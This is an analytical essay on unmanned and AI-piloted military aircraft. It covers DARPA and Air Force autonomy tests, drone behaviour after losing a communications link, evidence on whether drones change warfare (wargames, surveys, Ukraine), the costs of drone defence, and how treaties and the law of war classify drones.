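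DARPA announced the X-62A's flights in April 2024 without saying which side had won. A declared victory would have been more impressive, but the X-62A only had to fly the fight competently and safely to show that close manoeuvring doesn't require a human leader.

The X-62A needed help with sensing because it had no radar at the time. It appears to have received the F-16's position over a data link, and an enemy would not share its position that way. Rogoway's site, TWZ, reports that in a later test, an X-62A carrying an infrared search-and-track pod used its AI software to intercept a T-38 jet that was playing the enemy. Such a pod detects the heat of other aircraft without sending out a signal that would reveal its own position. A drone with one could look for targets without relying on a fighter's radar.

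But the testers had decided in advance that the T-38 was the enemy, so this flight, like AlphaDogfight, left out the harder job of deciding which aircraft to fight. The X-62A flights also involved no live missiles, so nobody had to work out what permission the software would need to fire one.

### A radio close by

Communications may be the best reason to keep a manned aircraft near the drones. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a fighter is 30 kilometres from a drone and a ground station is 300 kilometres away, the fighter's signal arrives 100 times as strong, assuming similar transmitters and antennas. An enemy jamming from the same place would need 100 times as much power to drown out the fighter's signal as the ground station's.

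The curve of the Earth also limits the range of direct radio links. A ground station with an antenna 10 metres high can reach a drone flying at 10,000 metres from up to about 425 kilometres away. Two aircraft at that height can reach each other at almost twice that distance. Beyond the horizon, a ground crew needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay its messages, and an enemy can attack those relays as well.

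The nearby aircraft doesn't need a pilot for any of this, since an unmanned relay flying 30 kilometres from the drone would send just as strong a signal. The fighter's advantage is that it carries a human decision-maker. If the enemy cuts every long-range link, a fighter pilot can still direct a drone 30 kilometres away, whereas an unmanned relay would have no contact with a human. This seems to me the only dependence on manned aircraft that engineers couldn't remove with a better sensor or a different control station.

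The Air Force has only begun to test such links in a large formation. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew to Florida in early December for Emerald Flag, an exercise focused on networks and command. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes it as the CCAs' largest evaluation so far. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit preparing CCAs for service, said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain. He wanted to learn whether the radio and the target-marking button work, and how far pilots come to trust the drones. These are basic questions for aircraft already in production, and no results from the exercise have been published yet.

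The drones flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada and can't refuel in flight, so they can travel far without a manned tanker. Trevithick and Altman think manned chase aircraft surely accompanied them, because American aviation rules restrict where unmanned aircraft may fly. This dependence on manned aircraft comes from sharing the sky with airliners and would matter much less in a war.

The organisers of an exercise can include jamming, but they know which radios the drones carry, decide when the jamming starts and can stop it if an aircraft becomes dangerous. A real enemy might spend years looking for a weakness the organisers never thought of, then keep it secret until war begins. Even excellent results from Emerald Flag would therefore be weak evidence of how long the links would last in combat.

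### Return, hold, continue or choose

Suppose a pilot sends a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) to shoot down an enemy tanker aircraft 200 kilometres ahead, and jamming cuts the link before the drone arrives. The drone could then do any of four things, depending on its programming.

| Response | What the CCA does | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home with its missiles | The tanker survives |
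| Hold | Circles at a chosen point until the link comes back | Time, while the drone burns fuel |
| Continue | Looks for the tanker and fires | Little, but nobody can call off the attack |
| Choose anew | Attacks something else if the tanker has gone | Little, but nobody has chosen the new target |

Planners can combine these, for example by having the drone hold for ten minutes and then return.

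Returning to base after losing the link is the cautious choice, but it doesn't always work. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and an American fighter fired a missile at it to stop it leaving the country. The following year a software fault kept a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, from following its lost-link instructions, and the aircraft entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. A drone also has to know where it is to find its way home. Iran claimed it captured an American RQ-170 in 2011 by jamming its link and feeding it false GPS signals, though American officials blamed a malfunction.

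Continuing toward a target that a person has already approved is a compromise that works well for a bridge but less well for the tanker, which flies at about 800 kilometres an hour. If the drone loses track of the tanker for three minutes, it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its last position, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. The drone may then find a large aircraft that is probably the same tanker, but may be a different tanker or an airliner. The longer the drone searches, the closer it comes to choosing a new target itself, even though nobody has changed its orders.

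DARPA tested how drones operate when cut off from human direction in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). In trials at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, which DARPA reported in March 2019, a human mission commander gave objectives to a group of up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. The drones shared information, divided the work and searched for targets protected by simulated air defences. The testers then denied them communications and GPS for extended periods. The drones continued to pursue their objectives without live human direction, and made simulated attacks on targets the planners knew about and on "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission.

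CODE is stronger evidence than the CCA flights that a group of drones can stay useful without a manned aircraft, because the testers deliberately cut the communications link. One commander could supervise so many drones partly because they needed so little direction. But it is unclear whether the commander's objectives covered the pop-up targets, as the order for the radar box would have, or whether the software made a new decision. Either is easier to accept on a test range, where every target belongs to the testers.

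How a drone behaves after losing its communications link is the hardest test of the view that unmanned aircraft are an extension of manned forces, because both sides have a case while the link works. Supporters can point to the person who approves the shot, and critics can point to everything the software does before that. If the link fails and the drone goes home, it still depends on people but is no longer useful. If it keeps fighting, it is still useful, but only because people decided enough beforehand or because the software is deciding now.

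Supporters can reply that a drone out of contact could still carry out a pilot's orders, as a ship's captain carried out an admiral's. For centuries, admirals sent captains far beyond signalling distance, and nobody thought their ships had stopped being part of the fleet. The comparison seems right for a narrow order, such as destroying one bridge. But unlike a drone, a captain who met an unfamiliar ship could send a boat across, ask questions and answer for the decision afterwards. Supporters who make this comparison also give up part of their original claim, because they now treat the drone as an extension of an order, and the manned aircraft that sent it could be anywhere.

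Testers would learn more about the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) by cutting its link without warning than by firing another missile. They could do this after a pilot had assigned it a target aircraft, then send a second aircraft of similar size across its path. The test would show whether the CCA returned home, waited, stayed with its assigned target or switched to the second aircraft.

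## Whether unmanned weapons change the character of war

Unmanned weapons could change how wars begin and how armies fight them even if a person approves every shot. Military writers distinguish the nature of war (what all wars share, such as violence for political ends) from its character (how people fight in a given period). Few think drones have changed war's nature. The dispute about its character covers how readily governments use force, how they react to losing a drone, what it costs to stop cheap drones, and what has happened on the battlefield. The evidence is much better on some of these points than on others.

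### How readily governments use force

Voters dislike casualties among their own soldiers, so a weapon that puts none of those soldiers at risk removes one reason for elected leaders to stay out of a fight. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested this argument on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through an online market for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to hit terrorists, punish a government that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings, or protect a government from its internal opponents.

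Participants supported using drones more than ground troops for all four purposes, and more than piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small: average support for a drone attack was just below "somewhat approve", and switching to another kind of force moved it only part of the way towards "somewhat disapprove". Using drones instead of ground troops affected support about as much as whether the participant was a man or a woman. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but wouldn't make an unpopular war popular.

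Even this modest effect may be an overestimate. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous for troops, so participants who read "drones" may imagine a different conflict from those who read "ground troops". *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three further survey experiments that dealt with this by telling participants that the weather had determined whether the military would use drones or ground troops. Support for the attack then didn't differ between the two.

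A real president would rarely blame the weather, and could remind voters that no American was in danger. The replication therefore doesn't rule out an effect in actual politics, but it makes it hard to argue that drones greatly weaken public resistance to war.

Leaders may be more sensitive than voters to whether an aircraft has a crew. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research in which American presidents and national security officials, as well as the public, were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The evidence on leaders is more relevant than surveys of the public, because most small military operations never become an election issue. A president who would hesitate to send a pilot over a disputed border might send a drone without much discussion.

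Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue that the spread of drones has made civil wars easier to start, longer, deadlier and more likely to draw in foreign states. The claim about foreign states is plausible, since a government can send drones to a friendly faction more cheaply, and with less embarrassment, than it can send pilots. The claim that drones prolong wars is harder to establish, because a government or rebel group stuck in a long war has more reason to buy them. Long wars would therefore tend to involve more drones even if drones had no effect on how long wars last.

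Autonomy adds little to the effect unmanned weapons have on decisions to use force. As Walsh and Schulzke observe, the crew of a remotely piloted drone is already far from the fighting, so replacing the crew with software can't reduce the risk to them much further. If drones make force easier to choose, it is because nobody is aboard, which is as true of a Reaper as of a fully autonomous aircraft.

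### Losing a machine and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist who commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, uses the two cases to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that governments retaliate less when they lose an unmanned machine than when they lose a crewed one.

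The two Turkish incidents differed in more than the presence of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames in which only that changed. The wargames, described in *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), took place in the autumn of 2017. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

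None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. The teams that lost a drone often joked about it. A participant on one team asked where to bury the survivors, and that team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

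Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be the same three that had a dead crew is 1 in 35.

A more serious objection is that the game compared a lost machine with four deaths, so it can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having a crew. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. Alnajar's review of Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* describes a case that fits this finding. In February 2018, Israel reportedly destroyed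 more than half of Syria's air defences after losing an F-16 whose pilot had survived.

The participants in the games were also American planners rather than presidents. The drone they lost was an old model worth about $4 million, and one participant called it "mostly disposable". A government might react differently to losing something rare and expensive.

In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone worth $130 million. The United States prepared to strike Iranian radars and missile batteries, but President Trump called off the attack. The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iran, quotes an official who said that planes were already in the air. According to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019), Trump said that none had taken off and that he had never given final approval. He said he cancelled the strike because a general had told him to expect 150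 deaths, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been aboard the aircraft.

The case only narrowly supports Lin-Greenberg's argument. Officials had responded to the loss of a machine by preparing an attack that they expected to kill 150 people. The strike might have gone ahead if the estimated death toll had been lower or someone else had been president.

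### More shooting, less retaliation

If shooting down a drone is unlikely to start a war, governments have less reason to refrain from doing it. They also have less reason to keep their own drones away from a rival's border. Lin-Greenberg accepts both points and demonstrated the first in a separate wargame. Alnajar reports that in one of the book's surveys, officers were five times as likely to shoot down an unmanned Shahed 129 as an equally threatening crewed Su-25.

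Events in Europe in 2025 followed this pattern. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Russia often flew drones into NATO territory and that NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them, but nobody tried to shoot them down.

In a February 2026 talk reported by Vercesi (2026), Lin-Greenberg predicted that conflicts would be more frequent but generally less intense. Alnajar objects that the book never draws a conclusion about overall violence from "more frequent" and "less escalatory". The criticism is fair, because total violence could rise or fall. The figures in this example are invented, except for the fivefold difference in willingness to shoot.

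| | Crewed aircraft | Drones, same number of flights | Drones, five times as many flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights near a rival's border each year | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that the rival shoots down each one | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected shootdowns | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that a shootdown leads to a retaliatory strike | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected retaliatory strikes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Shooting down a drone is one-tenth as likely to lead to a strike as shooting down a crewed aircraft. If drones replace crewed flights one for one, the expected number of strikes halves. If their low risk tempts the government to fly five times as often, the expected number is two and a half times what it was with crewed aircraft. Nobody has good enough data to say which case is closer to reality, and the answer probably varies between pairs of rivals.

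Restraint of this kind also concerns how a country reacts to losing a drone, not how it reacts when a drone hits its people. People under attack have no reason to be less angry because the weapon had no pilot. Alnajar notes that the systematic case studies in Lin-Greenberg's book end in May 2022, so they leave out Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones.

The wargames also did not include a mixed team. If an enemy fires at an unmanned wingman two kilometres from an F-22, the missile might hit the F-22 instead, and its pilot could reasonably treat the shot as an attack on her. A drone flying alone gives both governments a way to back down, which they may not have if it is flying beside a manned fighter.

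### The price of stopping a cheap drone

During the 2026 war with Iran, the Gulf states had to defend themselves against large numbers of Iranian attack drones. Sputnik Serbia (2026) put the price of one drone at $20,000 and the missile that shot it down at $4 million. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in making American weapons look wasteful, but the comparison is reasonable because a modern Patriot missile does cost about $4 million. Other estimates for such drones run to about $50,000, but even then the missile would cost about 80 times as much as the drone.

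At those prices the defender spends 200 times as much as the attacker. But the defender is paying to protect whatever the drone was about to hit, so the ratio alone does not support the common conclusion that defence has become unaffordable.

Suppose a drone that is not stopped has an even chance of destroying its target, and a $4 million missile has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the drone. Firing the missile to protect a parked F-35A worth $82.5 million saves an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × $82.5 million, or about $37 million. Firing it to protect a $500,000 warehouse saves an average of $225,000, far less than the missile costs. Under these assumptions, the missile is worth firing if the target is worth more than about $8.9 million or has people inside.

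*Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that the United States, India and others have been racing to build interceptor drones that cost about $5,000 each. Even if such an interceptor hits only half the time, it greatly changes how the cost of defence compares with the cost of attack.

| | $4 million missile | $5,000 interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of stopping the attacker | 90% | 50% |
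| Average cost of stopping one attacker | $4.4 million | $10,000 |
| That cost as a multiple of a $20,000 attacker | 222 | 0.5 |
| Target value above which a shot pays for itself | $8.9 million | $20,000 |

The defender now spends half as much as the attacker. The table understates the cost of interception, because it leaves out the radars that detect the attack and the crews who have to be within a short flight of every likely target. Small interceptors also can't stop a ballistic missile. Still, a shortage of cheap interceptors, rather than a permanent reversal in the economics of attack and defence, explains the advantage that cheap drones appeared to have in early 2026.

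The number of missiles a defender has can matter more than their price. An attacker can send 1,000 drones for $20 million. A defender with 300 missiles could justify every shot by the value of the drone's target and still run out with about 700 drones to come. Once missiles are scarce, the main reason not to fire one at a drone is that it may be needed to stop a ballistic missile later.

*The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had warned about dwindling stocks of missiles for two American air-defence systems, Patriot and THAAD. This is strong evidence that a long bombardment can exhaust a rich country's defences. It is weaker evidence about cheap drones, because THAAD is designed to stop ballistic missiles, and Patriot batteries also use much of their stock against them.

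Russia has used drones to create this kind of shortage. According to a February 2024 assessment by CNAS, Russian forces launched them alongside more expensive cruise and ballistic missiles to use up Ukrainian interceptors and reveal the location of air defences. CNAS also judged electronic warfare, such as jamming, to be the most effective way to stop drones. Jamming costs almost nothing per drone, so comparing the cost of one drone with that of one interceptor missile leaves out the cheapest defence.

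### Ukraine in 2026

Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports casualty figures that Ukraine's Defence Ministry released on 27 October. In September, by Ukraine's count, Russia lost 46,230 soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return, and drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or about 70 per cent.

Ukraine and its units both have an interest in reporting high numbers. The units earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for more drones and other equipment. But the ministry says that every hit is on video and checked by a separate government body, which most armies have never been able to say about their claims. The reported share could be wrong by quite a lot without changing the conclusion that drones now cause most of the casualties.

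Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September that drones carry out more than 95 per cent of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This doesn't contradict the 70 per cent figure, which measures casualties rather than strikes. Many drones miss or hit an empty vehicle, while one artillery salvo can wound several people. Mines and rifles also cause casualties that nobody records as strikes.

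Drones have also changed how soldiers move. Rushton reports that the "kill zone", the strip of ground where drones make movement extremely dangerous, reaches 20 kilometres, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. A tank near the front is easy to see, and a much cheaper drone can destroy it. Russian military bloggers estimated in June that soldiers survive 20 to 35 minutes on average after reaching certain parts of the front, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026). The bloggers had no way to measure this properly, but they are mostly on Russia's side and had little reason to make its position sound worse.

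Attacks without any infantry are a much smaller part of the war. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots. In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said its machines had captured a position and some prisoners before any of its soldiers arrived. These are the brigades' own accounts of small actions. Fedorov was still calling for a new "Army of Robots" in September 2026, which suggests that Ukraine didn't yet have one on a large scale. The casualty figures are further evidence, since Russia could hardly lose 46,000 soldiers in a month if machines were doing most of its attacking.

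### The sceptics on air defence

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) makes the most careful case against a drone revolution. It starts from the contest between hiding and finding that has dominated air warfare since modern air defences appeared in the 1960s. An attacking aircraft tries to find targets on the ground before radars and missile crews find it. The defenders try to find the aircraft while keeping their own radars and vehicles hidden. The side that is better at both hiding and finding tends to win, and doing both well takes training, planning and several kinds of equipment that work together.

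Medium-altitude drones are hard to hide, slow and not very manoeuvrable, and they depend on a radio link. The Ukrainian air force had wanted the American Gray Eagle, but one of its pilots, quoted in Lawfare, put the chance of Russian air defences shooting the drone down at 90 per cent. The risk is lower if electronic warfare aircraft, decoys or missiles suppress the defences first, but that requires much of an ordinary air force, which a weak state doesn't have.

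The team tested three common claims about drones against wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. In an early version of the study, Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) reported that drones had not favoured the attacker, narrowed the gap between strong and weak, or replaced close combat.

Nagorno-Karabakh was the hardest of these wars for the sceptics to explain. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli loitering munitions to destroy Armenian tanks, artillery and air defences, and published the videos, which many people took as proof that the tank was finished. But many of the Armenian air defences were old Soviet models that struggled to detect small, slow aircraft. Azerbaijan was also richer and better equipped, and the war ended only after its infantry had fought their way into the hill town of Shusha. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* argues that in all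 three wars drones worked for skilled, well-equipped forces against much weaker enemies, and became less effective when advanced air defences arrived.

As of 2026, the argument about air defence has held up for the aircraft it was about, which Calcara and colleagues specified in 2023 were medium-altitude, long-endurance drones such as the Reaper and the TB2. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when Russian air defences were disorganised, but achieved much less once those defences were working.

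The 2022 argument mostly doesn't apply to the drones that now cause most of the casualties. Many of these are FPV (first-person view) drones, small aircraft that the operator flies while watching their camera feed through goggles. They fly low, cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and are too small and numerous for missile batteries to deal with.

The idea of a contest between hiding and finding does apply, perhaps better than the people who proposed it expected. Russian soldiers move in very small groups because a column is easy to find. Both armies jam each other's drones, hang nets over roads and search for drone operators. The contest has moved from the sky to the ground, and infantry now have to hide as carefully as bomber crews once did.

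So far, the sceptics seem right that drones do not favour the attacker. A 20-kilometre strip in which almost anything that moves is at risk mainly hurts the side trying to advance. The ministry itself praises drones for keeping the enemy away from Ukrainian positions.

The claim that drones don't narrow the gap between strong and weak now looks doubtful. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and drones have helped it hold most of the front. Iran could not match the air forces it faced in 2026, but its drones and missiles helped deplete its opponents' stocks of interceptors. Neither country has come close to winning by these means, and Russia has plenty of drones too, so the gap has narrowed only in some respects.

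Close combat hasn't ended either, since soldiers still have to occupy trenches. But if drones cause 70 per cent of the casualties, most soldiers who are killed or wounded never get close enough to fight anyone. "Not eclipsed" was accurate in 2021 but is now only partly true.

### Biddle and the world wars

Biddle (2023), a political scientist at Columbia University, studied the war in Ukraine and also found evolution. According to the Saltzman Institute's summary of his longer article, *Back in the Trenches*, the often very new equipment in Ukraine has produced mostly familiar results. How an army uses its technology often matters more than the technology itself, and both sides had already adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new weapons. The outcomes therefore looked more like those of the world wars than like a revolution.

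Biddle's argument is partly about policy. He thinks the US military should keep adapting as it always has, whereas people who believe in a revolution want it to make sudden and dramatic changes. An army that scrapped its tanks in 2021 because of videos from Nagorno-Karabakh would have regretted it a year later, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

In 2023 artillery was probably still causing most of the casualties in Ukraine. Three years later drones cause most of them, and tanks are rare near the front. Biddle could answer that armies have again adapted to a new danger by spreading out, digging in and finding countermeasures, and that the front still moves slowly and with terrible loss of life, much as it did in 1916.

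The disagreement depends on what counts as a change in character. Biddle mostly judges by outcomes, such as how much ground an offensive gains for its losses, and by that test the war in Ukraine still resembles older wars. If character means how people fight, as it usually does, it has changed a great deal. Machine guns and artillery also produced a stalemate in the First World War, yet hardly anybody concludes that they left the character of war unchanged.

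### Drones with people at the controls

A photograph in Rushton's article shows a Ukrainian serviceman training with an FPV drone, flown with a hand-held remote control. Many of the drones that have transformed the front line work this way. The operator watches the drone's video feed, chooses the soldier or vehicle to attack, and usually steers the drone until it explodes. Some newer models lock on to a target that the operator has chosen and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves, in case jamming cuts the link.

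The human-piloted drone has thus done the most to change how armies fight, and it is also one of the clearest examples of a weapon as an extension of its operator. The two sides of the wider debate often address different questions. The war in Ukraine shows that drones matter, but it doesn't prove that they are a separate class of weapon, because it doesn't show that they make their own decisions. The reply that a human flies every drone doesn't address whether war has changed, since a weapon can change war while its operator fully controls it. Machine guns did this in 1914, when they drove standing soldiers from the battlefield.

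The armies in Ukraine evidently understand how much these drones depend on people. CNAS describes the hunt for drone operators, using software that traces their location, as a key part of the contest. Hunting operators would achieve little if the drones could carry on without them. The danger to operators also weakens the comparison with the Reaper. A Reaper's crew may be on another continent, but an FPV operator is often only a few kilometres from the enemy, so the drone lowers its user's risk but comes nowhere near removing it.

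Most FPV drones are an extension of a person, not of a manned platform. The operator usually sits in a cellar or dugout with a radio and goggles. No tank, helicopter or fighter has to be nearby, and a tank near the front would mainly draw more drone attacks. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that people still direct unmanned weapons, but it does little to show that those weapons need manned vehicles beside them.

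A weapon can also be autonomous without changing the character of war. The Phalanx can fire without anyone's approval, but it only made ships somewhat harder to hit. Autonomous weapons might have much larger effects if armies used them to search whole regions for targets, and jamming in Ukraine gives both sides a reason to try this.

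## How treaties, law and armed forces classify unmanned weapons

Governments have to classify an armed drone whenever they sign an arms treaty, approve an export or assign the drone to a unit. They have treated the Reaper as a missile for some purposes and an aircraft for others. These classifications conflict mostly because the rules have different aims. Some limit how far a state can deliver a warhead, while others determine who may lawfully attack or whether a person has to choose the target.

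### Drones and the ban on cruise missiles

The longest dispute was about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, it banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban applied if the vehicle delivered weapons.

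In July 2014, after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that American armed drones "clearly fall under" the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty's category of land-based cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. The Reaper, for example, is an unmanned, winged aircraft that takes off from land, carries missiles and can fly about 1,850 kilometres. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov repeated the charge in February 2019 and dated the breach to 1999, according to the American Society of International Law. That date is hard to explain, since the US Air Force first fired a missile from a Predator in 2001.

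If Russia was right, the United States would have had to destroy its Predators and Reapers. That would have included unarmed Predators, because the treaty covered every missile of a type once a party had tested or deployed one to deliver weapons.

In a State Department fact sheet reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*, the United States replied that a missile is a one-way system, whereas an armed drone returns and flies again. The treaty's definition doesn't mention returning. But the negotiators measured a cruise missile's range by assuming that it flew until its fuel ran out, from the point of launch to the "point of impact", a method poorly suited to an aircraft that lands. They also defined a launcher as a fixed or mobile mechanism for launching the missile, whereas a Reaper uses a runway. The American reading therefore seems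 better, though Russia's was closer to the definition's literal wording.

The American test works less well for newer drones. A Shahed flies one way from a ground rack and has a range well over 500 kilometres, so it would be a banned cruise missile on either reading. The Valkyrie is reusable, but early versions took off from a launcher with rocket assistance and landed by parachute. On the American reading it is an aircraft, even if a commander sends it on a one-way mission.

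Russia probably didn't believe that armed drones threatened it as the banned missiles had. It was developing its own, including the Okhotnik, which first flew on 3 August 2019, the day after the treaty lapsed.

### Who may buy a large drone

The treaty bound only its parties, but governments still use a similar classification for exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among 35 countries, including the United States, Russia and Turkey, to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports in this category.

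The regime's members measure an unmanned aircraft's range one way, as if it weren't coming back. In the American reading of the INF Treaty, the Reaper counted as an aircraft because it returns, but that makes no difference under this regime. The Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms, which puts it in the strictest category. The regime doesn't cover the F-35, which can carry about 8,000 kilograms, because it has a pilot.

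There is some basis for this distinction. A government would need a willing pilot to use a fighter as a one-way nuclear missile, but it would only have to give a large drone new instructions. Still, most buyers of Reapers want them for surveillance and for firing small guided missiles. Several countries that couldn't get American drones, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, bought them from China, which isn't a member.

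In 2020 the United States began treating drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less strict category of the Missile Technology Control Regime. In September 2025 it said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of manned fighters. Officials no longer start from a presumption of refusal, though they still examine the buyer and Congress can still object. The other members didn't have to agree, because the regime isn't a treaty and each government applies it through its own law. Russia could therefore reinterpret it in the same way for its own customers.

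The change matters for loyal wingmen, which are too fast for the 2020 exception. Two AIM-120 missiles weigh about 320 kilograms, so a CCA carrying only those would fall below the 500-kilogram line. But members are supposed to consider what a drone could carry with less fuel, and a jet with a combat radius of 700 nautical miles has ample range to trade for a heavier payload. Without the change, an ally that already flies the F-35 could have found it harder to buy the cheaper drone meant to accompany it.

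The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports, lists unmanned combat aircraft as a separate entry under the same heading as manned combat aircraft. It puts remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of missiles under missiles. This seems the most sensible of the three arrangements, because it separates a Reaper from a Shahed without treating the Reaper as something entirely new. It is also the easiest to agree on, since a government may still buy a drone whichever heading it reports it under.

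### Aircraft without pilots and warships without crews

In the law of war, classification affects who may carry out an attack. The usual reference for air warfare is the *HPCR Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, which a group of experts at Harvard published in 2009. It isn't a treaty, but military lawyers use it widely. Under its definition, a military aircraft must meet four conditions:

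- the armed forces of a state operate it
- it carries that state's military markings
- a member of the armed forces commands it
- a crew under military discipline has "controlled, manned or preprogrammed" it

An aircraft can meet the last condition without a crew on board. A Reaper's crew controls it from the ground, and planners can preprogram a drone that then flies without a link. Both count as military aircraft and may attack, as a manned bomber may, and their operators must take the same precautions to protect civilians. The law therefore already treats unmanned aircraft as an extension of manned forces, at least as far as their legal status is concerned.

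The conditions exclude some operators. When CIA employees fly an armed drone, the armed forces aren't operating it, and the employees lack a soldier's legal protection from prosecution for taking part in the fighting. Software makes the last condition harder to apply, because Shield AI's engineers wrote the code that determines much of what a CCA does in the air, and they aren't under military discipline. The airmen who load the mission could be considered the crew, but they might do little of the programming if the software plans most of the mission.

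The law of the sea is less accommodating. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have national markings and a commissioned officer in command, and be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Some lawyers argue that a crew ashore is enough, since the rule is meant to ensure that someone answerable to the state is in charge. Governments had adopted similar conditions in 1907 for merchant ships converted into warships, partly to prevent a return to privateering, in which private owners attacked enemy shipping for profit. A naval officer who steers an armed boat from a control room doesn't raise that concern. But the text does require a crew, and the air manual shows that a definition can be worded to include craft that are controlled or preprogrammed instead of manned.

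Being a warship matters because the traditional rule allows only warships to attack and capture other vessels. A crewless boat that rams its target, like most of those Ukraine has used in the Black Sea, avoids the problem because it can be regarded as a weapon, much like a torpedo. In May 2025, however, Ukraine said that one of its boats had shot down Russian fighters with missiles. A boat that fires missiles and returns looks much more like a small warship than a torpedo. The distinction between one-way and reusable vehicles, which favoured the Reaper in the INF dispute, makes it harder to regard such a boat as a weapon.

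Status also affects whether others may seize the vehicle. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up a small American underwater drone that was collecting data off the Philippines. The Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune" vessel, which no other state may seize, while the Chinese Defence Ministry described it as an unidentified device that might endanger shipping. China returned it five days later. A government ship on non-commercial service has immunity even if it isn't a warship, so the American position required the drone to be a ship but not to have a crew.

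### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Removing the pilot from an aircraft requires little new review if the bombs are the same and people still choose the targets, but new targeting software requires much more, even on an old aircraft.

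This suggests that a weapon's legal review should be repeated when its software changes. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS called for a new review of any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. An air force that updates its drones every month might then need a lawyer on the software team, because a year-long review would be out of date before it finished.

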